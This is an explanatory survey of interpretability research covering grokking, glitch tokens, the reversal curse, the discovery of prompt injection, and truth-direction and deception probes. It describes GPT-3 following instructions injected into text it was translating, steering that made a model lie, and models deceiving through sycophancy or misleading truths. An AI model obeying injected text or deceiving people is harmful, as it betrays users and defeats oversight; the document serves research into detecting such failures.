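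Gromov could not find weights for modular multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later supplied them. There was already reason to expect such weights to exist. OpenAI's paper had pointed out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime $p$ is the same as adding modulo $p-1$ once the numbers are relabelled, so the two tasks are equivalent for a network that sees only abstract symbols.

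### Google's two accounts

In August 2023 a team at Google published an interactive article for a wider audience, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023). They placed the numbers on a circle by hand and trained the rest of a tiny network, which added perfectly modulo 67 with five neurons and 20 weights. They then found the same pattern in a network of 3,216 weights trained from scratch. In a forum note, *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce and Ghandeharioun (2023) were surprised that this construction had taken so long to find when so many people had been studying the problem for 18 months. Gromov had published a very similar solution seven months earlier, which their article credits as a mathematically exact version, and they mainly made it more compact.

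A month later, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind asked why a network that has already memorised its training data would change at all. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* defines a mechanism's efficiency as how confident its answers are for a given amount of weight. A memorising mechanism becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it must store every example, while a general algorithm's efficiency stays the same.

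Suppose the general algorithm needs 30 units of weight and memorising needs 2 units per 100 examples. Memorising then needs less weight below 1,500 examples, the critical size, and the algorithm needs less above it. Weight decay pushes the network towards whichever needs less weight, but the network learns to memorise sooner, so it switches to the algorithm late. The DeepMind team confirmed two odd predictions of this account. A network that has grokked will go back to memorising if its training continues on a set smaller than the critical size (*ungrokking*). Near the critical size, a network may switch only partly (*semi-grokking*), and one such network levelled off at 83% accuracy.

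Nanda's post had already argued the central idea, that memorising gets more complex with more data while the general solution doesn't, so their complexities must cross at some point. Varma and colleagues cite the later paper for this kind of explanation and say they are making it specific enough to test. Four of the five DeepMind authors had given Nanda feedback on his work, and at the time of the interview he was about to join DeepMind. This was an open follow-up between people who knew each other, and its main contribution was the new predictions.

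The efficiency account depends on weight decay, but grokking can occur without it. OpenAI used none in its most dramatic run, which took a million steps. Gromov saw grokking with the simplest training method and nothing to keep the weights small, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that their networks grokked only when something did. Other training choices, such as the optimiser and the measure of error, may explain the difference. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Max Tegmark of the MIT group produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules by adjusting the initial size of the weights, though the effect was weaker than in arithmetic.

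### Clocks, pizzas and cosets

In June 2023 the MIT researchers showed that Nanda's algorithm was not the only one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call his algorithm the Clock because it adds angles as a clock hand does. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply. When they held the attention constant so that the network couldn't use it to multiply, they found a different method, which they call the Pizza.

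The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All the pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which "slice" the midpoint falls in. The resulting score on each circle is

$$\left|\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, so the network can't tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. It gets round this by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. With one circle the researchers' network was right 32.8% of the time, and with three, 91.4%.

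The extra factor makes the two methods easy to distinguish. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in a single circle's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock, so Nanda's account of his own network still holds. But a small change in design can lead to another algorithm, and some networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither. The five-neuron network from Google is closer to a Pizza, since its score contains the square of the same factor. Liu's 2022 paper had already included a toy network in which the midpoint of two embeddings gave the answer, and it mentioned "pizza slices".

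A second dispute is harder to settle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, extended the algorithm to other *groups*, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the ways of shuffling five cards. Mathematicians can represent each operation $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying the matrices combines the operations. The paper proposed that networks learn these matrices and score each answer by

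$$\text{score}(c) \propto \text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For modular addition the matrices are rotations. The trace of a rotation by an angle $\theta$ is $2\cos\theta$, so the formula gives back $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and the Clock becomes a special case.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined networks trained on shuffles and found no sign that they multiplied such matrices, apart from one trivial case. It explains their behaviour with *cosets*, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. One coset, for example, contains every shuffle that moves the top card to third place. On this account, the network counts the cosets that contain both the true result and the candidate $c$. The count is highest for the right answer, because a wrong one is missing from some of the cosets that contain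 the true result.

The two accounts are easy to confuse because a function that depends only on cosets also shows up as a few strong components in the generalised Fourier transform that Chughtai and his co-authors used. Finding those components is therefore weak evidence for matrix multiplication. A plot in OpenAI's original paper had already given some support to the coset account, because the results clustered by coset in a network trained on shuffles of five objects. The matrix account is still used, and *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) builds on it to describe operations that do not form a group.

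### From toy networks to large ones

Nanda later reviewed his own post. He called it one of the coolest pieces of research he had done, but thought people often overrated it. In his view, its main value was proving that someone could recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He considered the algorithm and the explanation of grokking much less interesting. He thought that the Fourier methods suit modular addition and little else, that grokking appears only when the settings are just right, and that people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to understand. He still hoped the result would help explain how language models add.

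It has helped to some extent. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three open models with six to eight billion parameters. These models represent a number as a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for its size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add with a version of the Clock, though they could not establish exactly how the MLPs turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

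Less than two months later, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described a different mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the total and another to recall that the final digits, 6 and 9, have a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

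Both accounts describe a large model doing addition modulo 10 alongside an estimate of size, since a circle that repeats every 10 keeps track of the last digit. They differ over whether the model rotates to the last digit or looks it up. A lookup table needs only 100 pairs of digits and gives the same answers as a rotation, so no one can tell from the answers alone which method the model uses. The two teams also used different methods on different models, and each may be right about its own model.

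## Glitch tokens, the reversal curse and other anomalies found in language models from outside

Nanda could explain grokking because his network was small enough to take apart. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model whose weights are secret, but they can type anything into it and see how it responds. In 2022 and 2023 this led to several well-known discoveries about OpenAI's models, including that ChatGPT could not repeat certain words and that GPT-3 could recall some facts in only one direction. Anthropic had published evidence of the one-way recall a month earlier, using a very different method.

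### Words that ChatGPT could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens by accident. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* describes their two months of work in the MATS fellowship on finding prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. They adjusted the prompt's embeddings little by little to raise the probability of that output. Because most points in embedding space match no real token, they also had to keep the search close to points that do. A 2019 academic paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, had already described a similar search.

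To learn more about the space they were searching, they sorted the embeddings into clusters. Many clusters made sense, but the same few nonsensical strings kept appearing nearest to the cluster centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (some tokens begin with a space). In GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, many of these strings were among the closest to the average embedding.

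Rumbelow and Watkins found little explanation for the tokens through web searches, so they tried them on ChatGPT. When told to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and when told to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182". An older GPT-3 model gave stranger replies, including evasions, insults and "You are a banana." Some of its answers varied between attempts, even at a setting that should always give the same answer.

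They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374 of them correctly. About 241 of these were fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website". The other 133 or so became known as glitch tokens.

### How a vocabulary produces glitch tokens

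Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokens came from a mismatch between two bodies of text, and later work supports this explanation. A tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs that often occur together, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A username that appears thousands of times in the sample can therefore become a single token. One reader of the post found one source that contained " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and three other names from the list.

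Developers then train the model, often on different text. If they have filtered out the pages full of usernames, the token hardly ever occurs. Apart from any weight decay, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears, so this one stays near its random starting value or shrinks towards zero. When a user types the name, the model receives a vector it has never learned to interpret. It can't fall back on the spelling, because that single vector represents the whole name.

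The model also has trouble *writing* the token, because the right answer at every training step is some other token and training keeps lowering this one's score. When asked to repeat the token, the model therefore fails at both reading and writing it.

This may also explain why the glitch tokens sat near the average embedding in GPT-J but unusually far from it in the largest GPT-2, which puzzled Rumbelow and Watkins. GPT-2 uses one table of vectors for both input and output, so training moves the vectors of unused tokens as it keeps lowering their scores. GPT-J has a separate input table, where the vectors of unused tokens barely move.

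### Finding the tokens automatically

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this account into a detector. Both worked at Cohere, a company that trains its own language models. For models with separate tables, they looked for input embeddings of unusually small size. For models with a shared table, they averaged the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, giving a reference vector $u$, and measured how far each token's vector $e_i$ points away from it:

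$$d_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

A value near zero means that the token's vector points nearly the same way as those of the unused tokens. They prompted each model to repeat, one at a time, the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. When they tested the whole vocabulary of OLMo, an open model with public training data, over 90% of the tokens that failed were in that top 2%.

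Every model they tested had some under-trained tokens, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Several models share a tokenizer, which makes it possible to compare the effect of the training text:

| Model | Tokenizer | Under-trained tokens, of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
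| Phi-2 | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |

OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed glitch tokens as GPT-NeoX with nearly the same vocabulary, which is good evidence that these tokens come from a mismatch between the data used to train the tokenizer and the data used to train the model. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed case in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. Large vocabularies tend to make the problem worse. Google's Gemma 2B, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, had 3,161 confirmed cases.

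A single document can be enough to create a glitch token. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published the text used to train their tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens to one file of solutions to a word game.

OpenAI seems to have fixed ChatGPT within days. According to a 14 February 2023 update to the original post, the tokens no longer worked in ChatGPT but still worked in OpenAI's developer tool. But the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had other glitch tokens, such as "useRalative", and GPT-4o's larger tokenizer added phrases that apparently came from Chinese advertisements. Later forum posts that link to the original include *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (January 2025), on two Chinese models, and *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (September 2025).

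Rumbelow and Watkins called the glitch-token failure previously undocumented, and Land and Bartolo cite them, so the second paper is a follow-up rather than a parallel discovery. The reversal curse is a better candidate for parallel discovery.

### Three routes to the reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?" In August and September 2023, three groups published evidence that language models often can't make this inference.

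Anthropic's evidence came first, as one result in a long paper about something else. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, wanted to estimate how a model's answers would change if one more text were added to its training data. For a training text $z$ and the log-probability $f$ of a given answer, the estimate is

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

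Here $\nabla L(z)$ shows how the model's error on $z$ changes with its weights, and $H$ measures the curvature of the overall training error. Together they predict how training on $z$ would shift the weights, and $\nabla f$ converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. Nobody can compute $H^{-1}$ exactly for a large model, but an approximation let the team study models with up to 52 billion parameters.

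They noticed that the texts with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" always mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they invented Zorald Pfaff, first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Sentences that put his name last had a strong influence, however they were worded. Sentences that put his name first had much less, and deleting the words about the presidency from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone.

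The same thing happened with translation. Grosse and colleagues report that a text's influence on English-to-Mandarin translation fell at least tenfold when the Mandarin came before the English. Their printed example shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030, but Mandarin text with no English scored 0.020, so little of the remaining influence came from pairing the two languages.

Anthropic's 2023 paper "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" suggests that a model uses its lower layers to represent words it has read and its upper layers to represent words it is about to produce. Training on "George Washington was the first President" would then change how the model reads the name without helping it produce the name later. The paper also warns that its estimates hold only near the model's final weights and could miss other ways of learning.

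Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it directly. Two of the seven authors, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, had noticed it during an earlier project. The group invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the description first and 30 that put the name first, each in 30 wordings. Given a description, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had also put the description first, and 0% of the time if they had put the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help. The models could reverse a fact almost perfectly when it was in the prompt, so the failure concerns what they learn in training.

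The group also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name him as her son. Berglund and colleagues call this result tentative because they could not see GPT-4's training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided that problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Every biography began with the person's name. The models could not name a person from their details, even when the question gave all six and asked only for a first name. They improved only when the researchers moved the names later in the training text. Allen-Zhu (of Meta) and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence, it produced the next one 65.9%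 of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

| Work | Public date | How the model met the facts | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | August 2023 | Estimated effect of adding a text | Strong influence | No more than the name alone |
| Berglund and colleagues | September 2023 | Fine-tuning GPT-3 | 96.7% | 0% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 25 September 2023 | Training from scratch | Over 96% | Near 0% |

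The three studies have different weaknesses, so their shared finding is less likely to be an artifact of method than if it came from only one of them. Anthropic's relies on approximations and private models, Berglund's on fine-tuning with artificial facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li's on small models.

### How independent the three groups were

Berglund and colleagues describe the Anthropic study as contemporary with their own, and the Meta study, by Allen-Zhu and Li, as concurrent work that came out a few days after theirs. Allen-Zhu and Li also cite the reversal curse as a concurrent finding. They had circulated their first version inside Meta on 18 September, a week before its release, so the two groups reached the result at almost the same time. Neither paper's acknowledgements mention anyone from the other group, which makes this one of the clearest parallel discoveries in AI safety.

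The link to Anthropic is closer. Grosse's team thanks Owain Evans, who led the Berglund project, for feedback on its manuscript, and the Berglund group thanks Roger Grosse for comments on its own, so the two projects belong in the "shared people or conversations" grade. The Berglund group's reference list gives 28 June as the access date for the list of celebrities, so the work was probably under way before Anthropic published in August. But Evans may have seen Anthropic's draft by then, and the papers don't show who noticed the effect first.

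Other researchers soon looked for remedies. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed the curse to the usual training objective of predicting the next word. On a reversed task, a GLM model, which learns partly by filling gaps in text, scored about 80%, while Meta's Llama scored zero. Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that reading text in both directions was the answer, because models like BERT, which do so, are worse at recalling such facts even in the original order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept the usual objective but trained on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) took the original paper's invented celebrities as its starting point.

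### Who reported prompt injection first

The dispute over prompt injection is between two discoverers outside the labs. In September 2022, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed publicly that GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so. Willison (2022) wrote in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September that Goodside had posted his examples "yesterday", while The Decoder, a news site, dates them to the 12th. A difference in time zones would explain the discrepancy.

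Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) gives a much earlier date. Preamble, an AI security company, says it reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May and that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble kept the report private until 22 September. The web page links to an article from December 2022, so it was edited after publication. However, Preamble's Jon Cefalu made the same claim on 23 September in a comment under *prompt injection extraction attacks against ai systems* (2022), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. The comment shows that Preamble was making the claim by then, but doesn't confirm when it discovered the flaw.

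Goodside published the flaw first, but Preamble had probably found it about four months earlier. Preamble followed normal security practice by reporting it privately to the company before going public, and lost much of the credit as a result. There is no sign that Goodside knew of the report.

### Why anomalies favour outsiders

These experiments were cheap. Berglund and colleagues spent about $100 on OpenAI's services for each of their first two experiments, and Rumbelow and Watkins could test an entire vocabulary without training anything. The results were also easy to check, since anyone with an account could ask ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Far more people try odd inputs on a widely used product than its developer could employ, so someone curious enough to investigate is likely to encounter even a rare fault.

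The published record probably exaggerates the outsiders' advantage, because a company's staff can fix a fault without announcing it, while an outsider has good reason to publish. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked about GPT-3's inconsistent answers, insiders told them that small rounding errors were a known but rare cause. The two had found no documentation of this. OpenAI also had Preamble's report of prompt injection for months before the public heard of the problem.

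Explaining an anomaly is harder from outside. Rumbelow and Watkins had to guess what OpenAI had left out of its training data, and Land and Bartolo could check the link to training data directly only in a model whose developers had published that data. Products also change during a study. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", ChatGPT first answered "Followers", two weeks later answered "406", and then stopped partway through its answer. Anthropic could study how word order in a model's original training text affected the model because it had both the text and the weights. Berglund and colleagues tested only fine-tuning because training a large model from scratch would have cost too much.

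## Truth and honesty directions in language models, from 2023

Between April and October 2023, five groups published ways to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true, or to change the model's output by adding a direction to its activations. None of the groups was a frontier lab's own team. Researchers need a model's weights to see its activations, and most of the groups worked on models whose weights Meta had released.

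A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had shown in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models have some information about their own accuracy. They had models of up to 52 billion parameters propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better. The team also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia, a model could partly predict which maths and coding questions it would answer correctly, though its probabilities for those questions were badly calibrated. These methods relied on the model's stated probabilities or on further training, so they didn't show whether anyone could find the same information in the activations when the output was false.

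### Five papers in seven months

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) came first, on 26 April. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 short statements on six topics, and made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a classifier on activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. With Meta's OPT-6.7B, it averaged 71%, compared with 54% for asking the model directly with a few examples in the prompt. With Llama 2 it reached 83%, but Meta released that model in July, so this figure must come from a later revision of the paper. Because the classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, its accuracy showed that the activations contained information about whether a statement was true, but not that this information lay along a single direction.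 The classifier did worse on 245 sentences written by OPT, with a best accuracy of 64%, or 71% with a stricter threshold for calling a sentence true.

In June, a Harvard group used directions to change a model's answers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best head's probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token the model wrote, shifted each head's output $x$ to

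$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is that head's truth direction, $\sigma$ is how much activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get full marks by always answering "I have no comment". If the researchers set $\alpha$ too high, the model gave that answer more often. On plain LLaMA the gain was smaller, from 30.5% to 43.5%, and putting example answers in the prompt worked better (49.5%).

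Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed no labelled dataset at all. Their paper appeared in August, following a forum post in May. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds the difference between the activations to a later run:

$$h' = h + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-}).$$

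Given "I hate you because", GPT-2 XL continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love-minus-hate vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a vector for weddings added, over 90% of the model's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. The group steered topic and sentiment and did not study truth, but later work on honesty used the same operation.

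Two more papers came out days apart in October. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treated honesty as one of many concepts, including power-seeking and emotion, that researchers could read and control. Most of the lead authors worked at universities or at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The team told a chat model to be honest or dishonest, recorded its activations, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction in the differences. With this direction, they could tell which instruction the model had received in more than 90% of new examples. Adding the direction to the activations made the model answer honestly in the cases they tried, and subtracting it made the model lie about the world's highest mountain.

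*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used much simpler material, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", to test whether models represent truth itself or something correlated with it. In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

### Two ways to find a direction

Suppose that two entries of an activation depend on two properties of a statement. If the statement is true, that adds $(2, 0)$, and if it concerns a famous place, that adds $(2, 2)$. Four statements then give four points:

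| | Obscure place | Famous place | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| True | (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (3, 1) |

The *difference of means* subtracts the average false activation from the average true one:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}} = (3, 1) - (1, 1) = (2, 0).$$

This is exactly what truth adds. Fame cancels out because it is equally common in both classes.

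*Logistic regression* instead adjusts weights $w$ and a constant $b$ until $\text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, is high for true statements and low for false ones. If a straight line can separate the true statements from the false ones, training turns $w$ towards the direction with the widest gap between them. Here that direction is $(1, -1)$, which gives a reading of 2 for both true statements and 0 for both false ones.

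Logistic regression is the better classifier in this example. The difference of means, $(2, 0)$, cannot separate the true statement at $(2, 0)$ from the false one at $(2, 2)$, because both have the same value along it. But the difference of means is better for steering. Adding it to either false statement gives exactly the true statement about the same kind of place. Adding the logistic regression direction, $(1, -1)$, to the false statement at $(0, 0)$ adds all of "true" but also removes half of "famous". The probe classifies the result, $(1, -1)$, as true, although no statement in the table produces it.

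Marks and Tegmark give this argument for preferring the difference of means, $\theta$. When they classify new examples from the same dataset, they correct $\theta$ to $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma$ measures how the entries vary together within each class. If a little noise is added to the four points, the corrected direction is nearly the same as the one from logistic regression.

The Harvard group had already found that shifting LLaMA-7B's activations along the probes' weights raised its TruthfulQA score from 30.5% to only 34.8%, while shifting them along the difference of means raised it to 42.3%. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression classified the situations best, but its direction hardly changed what the model wrote.

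### Testing whether the model uses the direction

Marks and Tegmark used steering to test for causation. They gave Llama 2 a statement about a Spanish word, asked whether it was true, and added $\theta$ to the activations at the end of the statement. Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Their measure for false statements is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

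If $D$ is normally $-0.6$ for false statements and $0.6$ for true ones, and the shift raises the false ones to $0.3$, the effect is $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones. Subtracting $\theta$ from true statements gives the reverse test. The directions in the first three rows below came from statements about cities and their negations, which did not include the Spanish vocabulary used in testing.

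| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means, likely against unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference of means clearly did best in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the gap was much smaller in the largest one. The direction in the last row came from text that was neither true nor false, only likely or unlikely. As a probe, it did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, yet in the smaller model it changed the answers more than logistic regression did. So a causal effect shows that the answer depends on a direction, but not that the direction represents truth. In the Spanish statements, truth and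 likelihood had a correlation of 0.95, which may explain the result.

### Truth, honesty and likelihood

The 2023 papers agree that activations contain information about truth that a model's output can miss. But they contrasted different things to find their directions:

| Work | First public in 2023 | What the researchers contrasted |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | April | True and false statements |
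| Turner and colleagues | May (forum post) | One prompt and its opposite |
| Li and colleagues | June | True and false answers to misleading questions |
| Zou and colleagues | October | Instructions to be honest and to be dishonest |
| Marks and Tegmark | October | True and false statements; likely and unlikely text |

*Likelihood* is the probability a language model assigns to a text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, so the completed sentence is likely but false. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", partly because longer sentences are less probable. Their classifier scored the flat-Earth sentence at 0.03 and the other at 0.62, where 1 means true.

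*Truth* is a property of a statement, while *honesty* concerns whether a speaker asserts what it believes. An honest speaker with a mistaken belief says something false. Zou and colleagues make this distinction, but their honesty direction comes from instructions to lie. A model that lies on request is also being obedient, and Marks and Tegmark exclude such cases from their study as "compliance". The detector Zou and colleagues built from the honesty direction also reacted to the words "say that I did better" when the model was only discussing whether to lie about a grade.

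In one of their largest results, Zou and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TruthfulQA. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability got 29.9% of the questions right, while using a truth direction read from the same model got up to 69.8%. They attribute much of the gap to dishonesty. However, the first figure measures which text the model predicts, and misconceptions are common in text, so the gap need not involve any intention to mislead.

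### Why the word "not" broke the probes

Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), raised the main objection in July, before the October papers. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and contrast-consistent search on LLaMA-30B. Classifiers trained on ordinary statements failed on negated statements of the same kind. They also argued that such methods would probably fail even if models have beliefs, because other properties of a statement, such as being commonly believed, fit the same labels.

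In response, Marks and Tegmark included negated statements and suggested why a probe might get them wrong. A model may represent how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France. The two are closely associated in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France", so a probe that learned association instead of truth would get negated statements backwards.

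In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described the pattern with two directions. Let $\tau$ be $1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $1$ for an ordinary statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is one that reverses under negation. Suppose $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. A true ordinary statement gives $(1, 2)$ and a false one $(-1, -2)$, so a probe trained on these learns the direction $(1, 2)$. A true negated statement gives $(1, -2)$, and its reading is $1 - 4 = -3$, so the probe calls it false. Training on equal numbers of both types cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

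Their classifier, which estimates both directions, was 94% accurate on simple statements. Bürger's summary on the Alignment Forum reports 95% accuracy on more realistic lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. That test used only 52 scenarios, taken from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which detected lies by asking the model unrelated questions afterwards, without using its activations. When a reader asked whether $t_G$ might be a mixture of other features, Bürger replied that he couldn't rule it out.

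Other researchers disagreed about how general the direction is. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reported that training on more than 40 varied datasets made probes transfer much better, and that variety mattered more than the amount of data. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argued that the directions for different tasks have little in common. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, proposed that a model has some general truth directions and many narrow ones, which would make the two results compatible. Their probes transferred well between most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reported that the directions work mainly for recalled facts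 and fail when the model has to calculate an intermediate result.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible account of why models would learn such directions. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear beside other true ones. In such data, the truth of the text so far helps predict what comes next, and the toy model developed a linear separation between true and false statements.

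### Deception probes

For safety, a detector has to catch a model that misleads people on purpose. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research trained probes on contrasting instructions, as Zou and colleagues had done. It tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in situations such as concealing insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. Apollo still considered this too weak to rely on as a defence.

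Later tests support that caution. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that earlier probes of this type raised false alarms on harmless responses and picked up irrelevant patterns. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. A better all-purpose probe raised AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by as much as 0.108, but that requires knowing in advance which type to expect. The wording of the training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

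Some deception contains no false statement for a truth probe to detect. For example, a seller asked whether a car has been in an accident might truthfully answer that it passed its last inspection. Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some reliably misled in this way.

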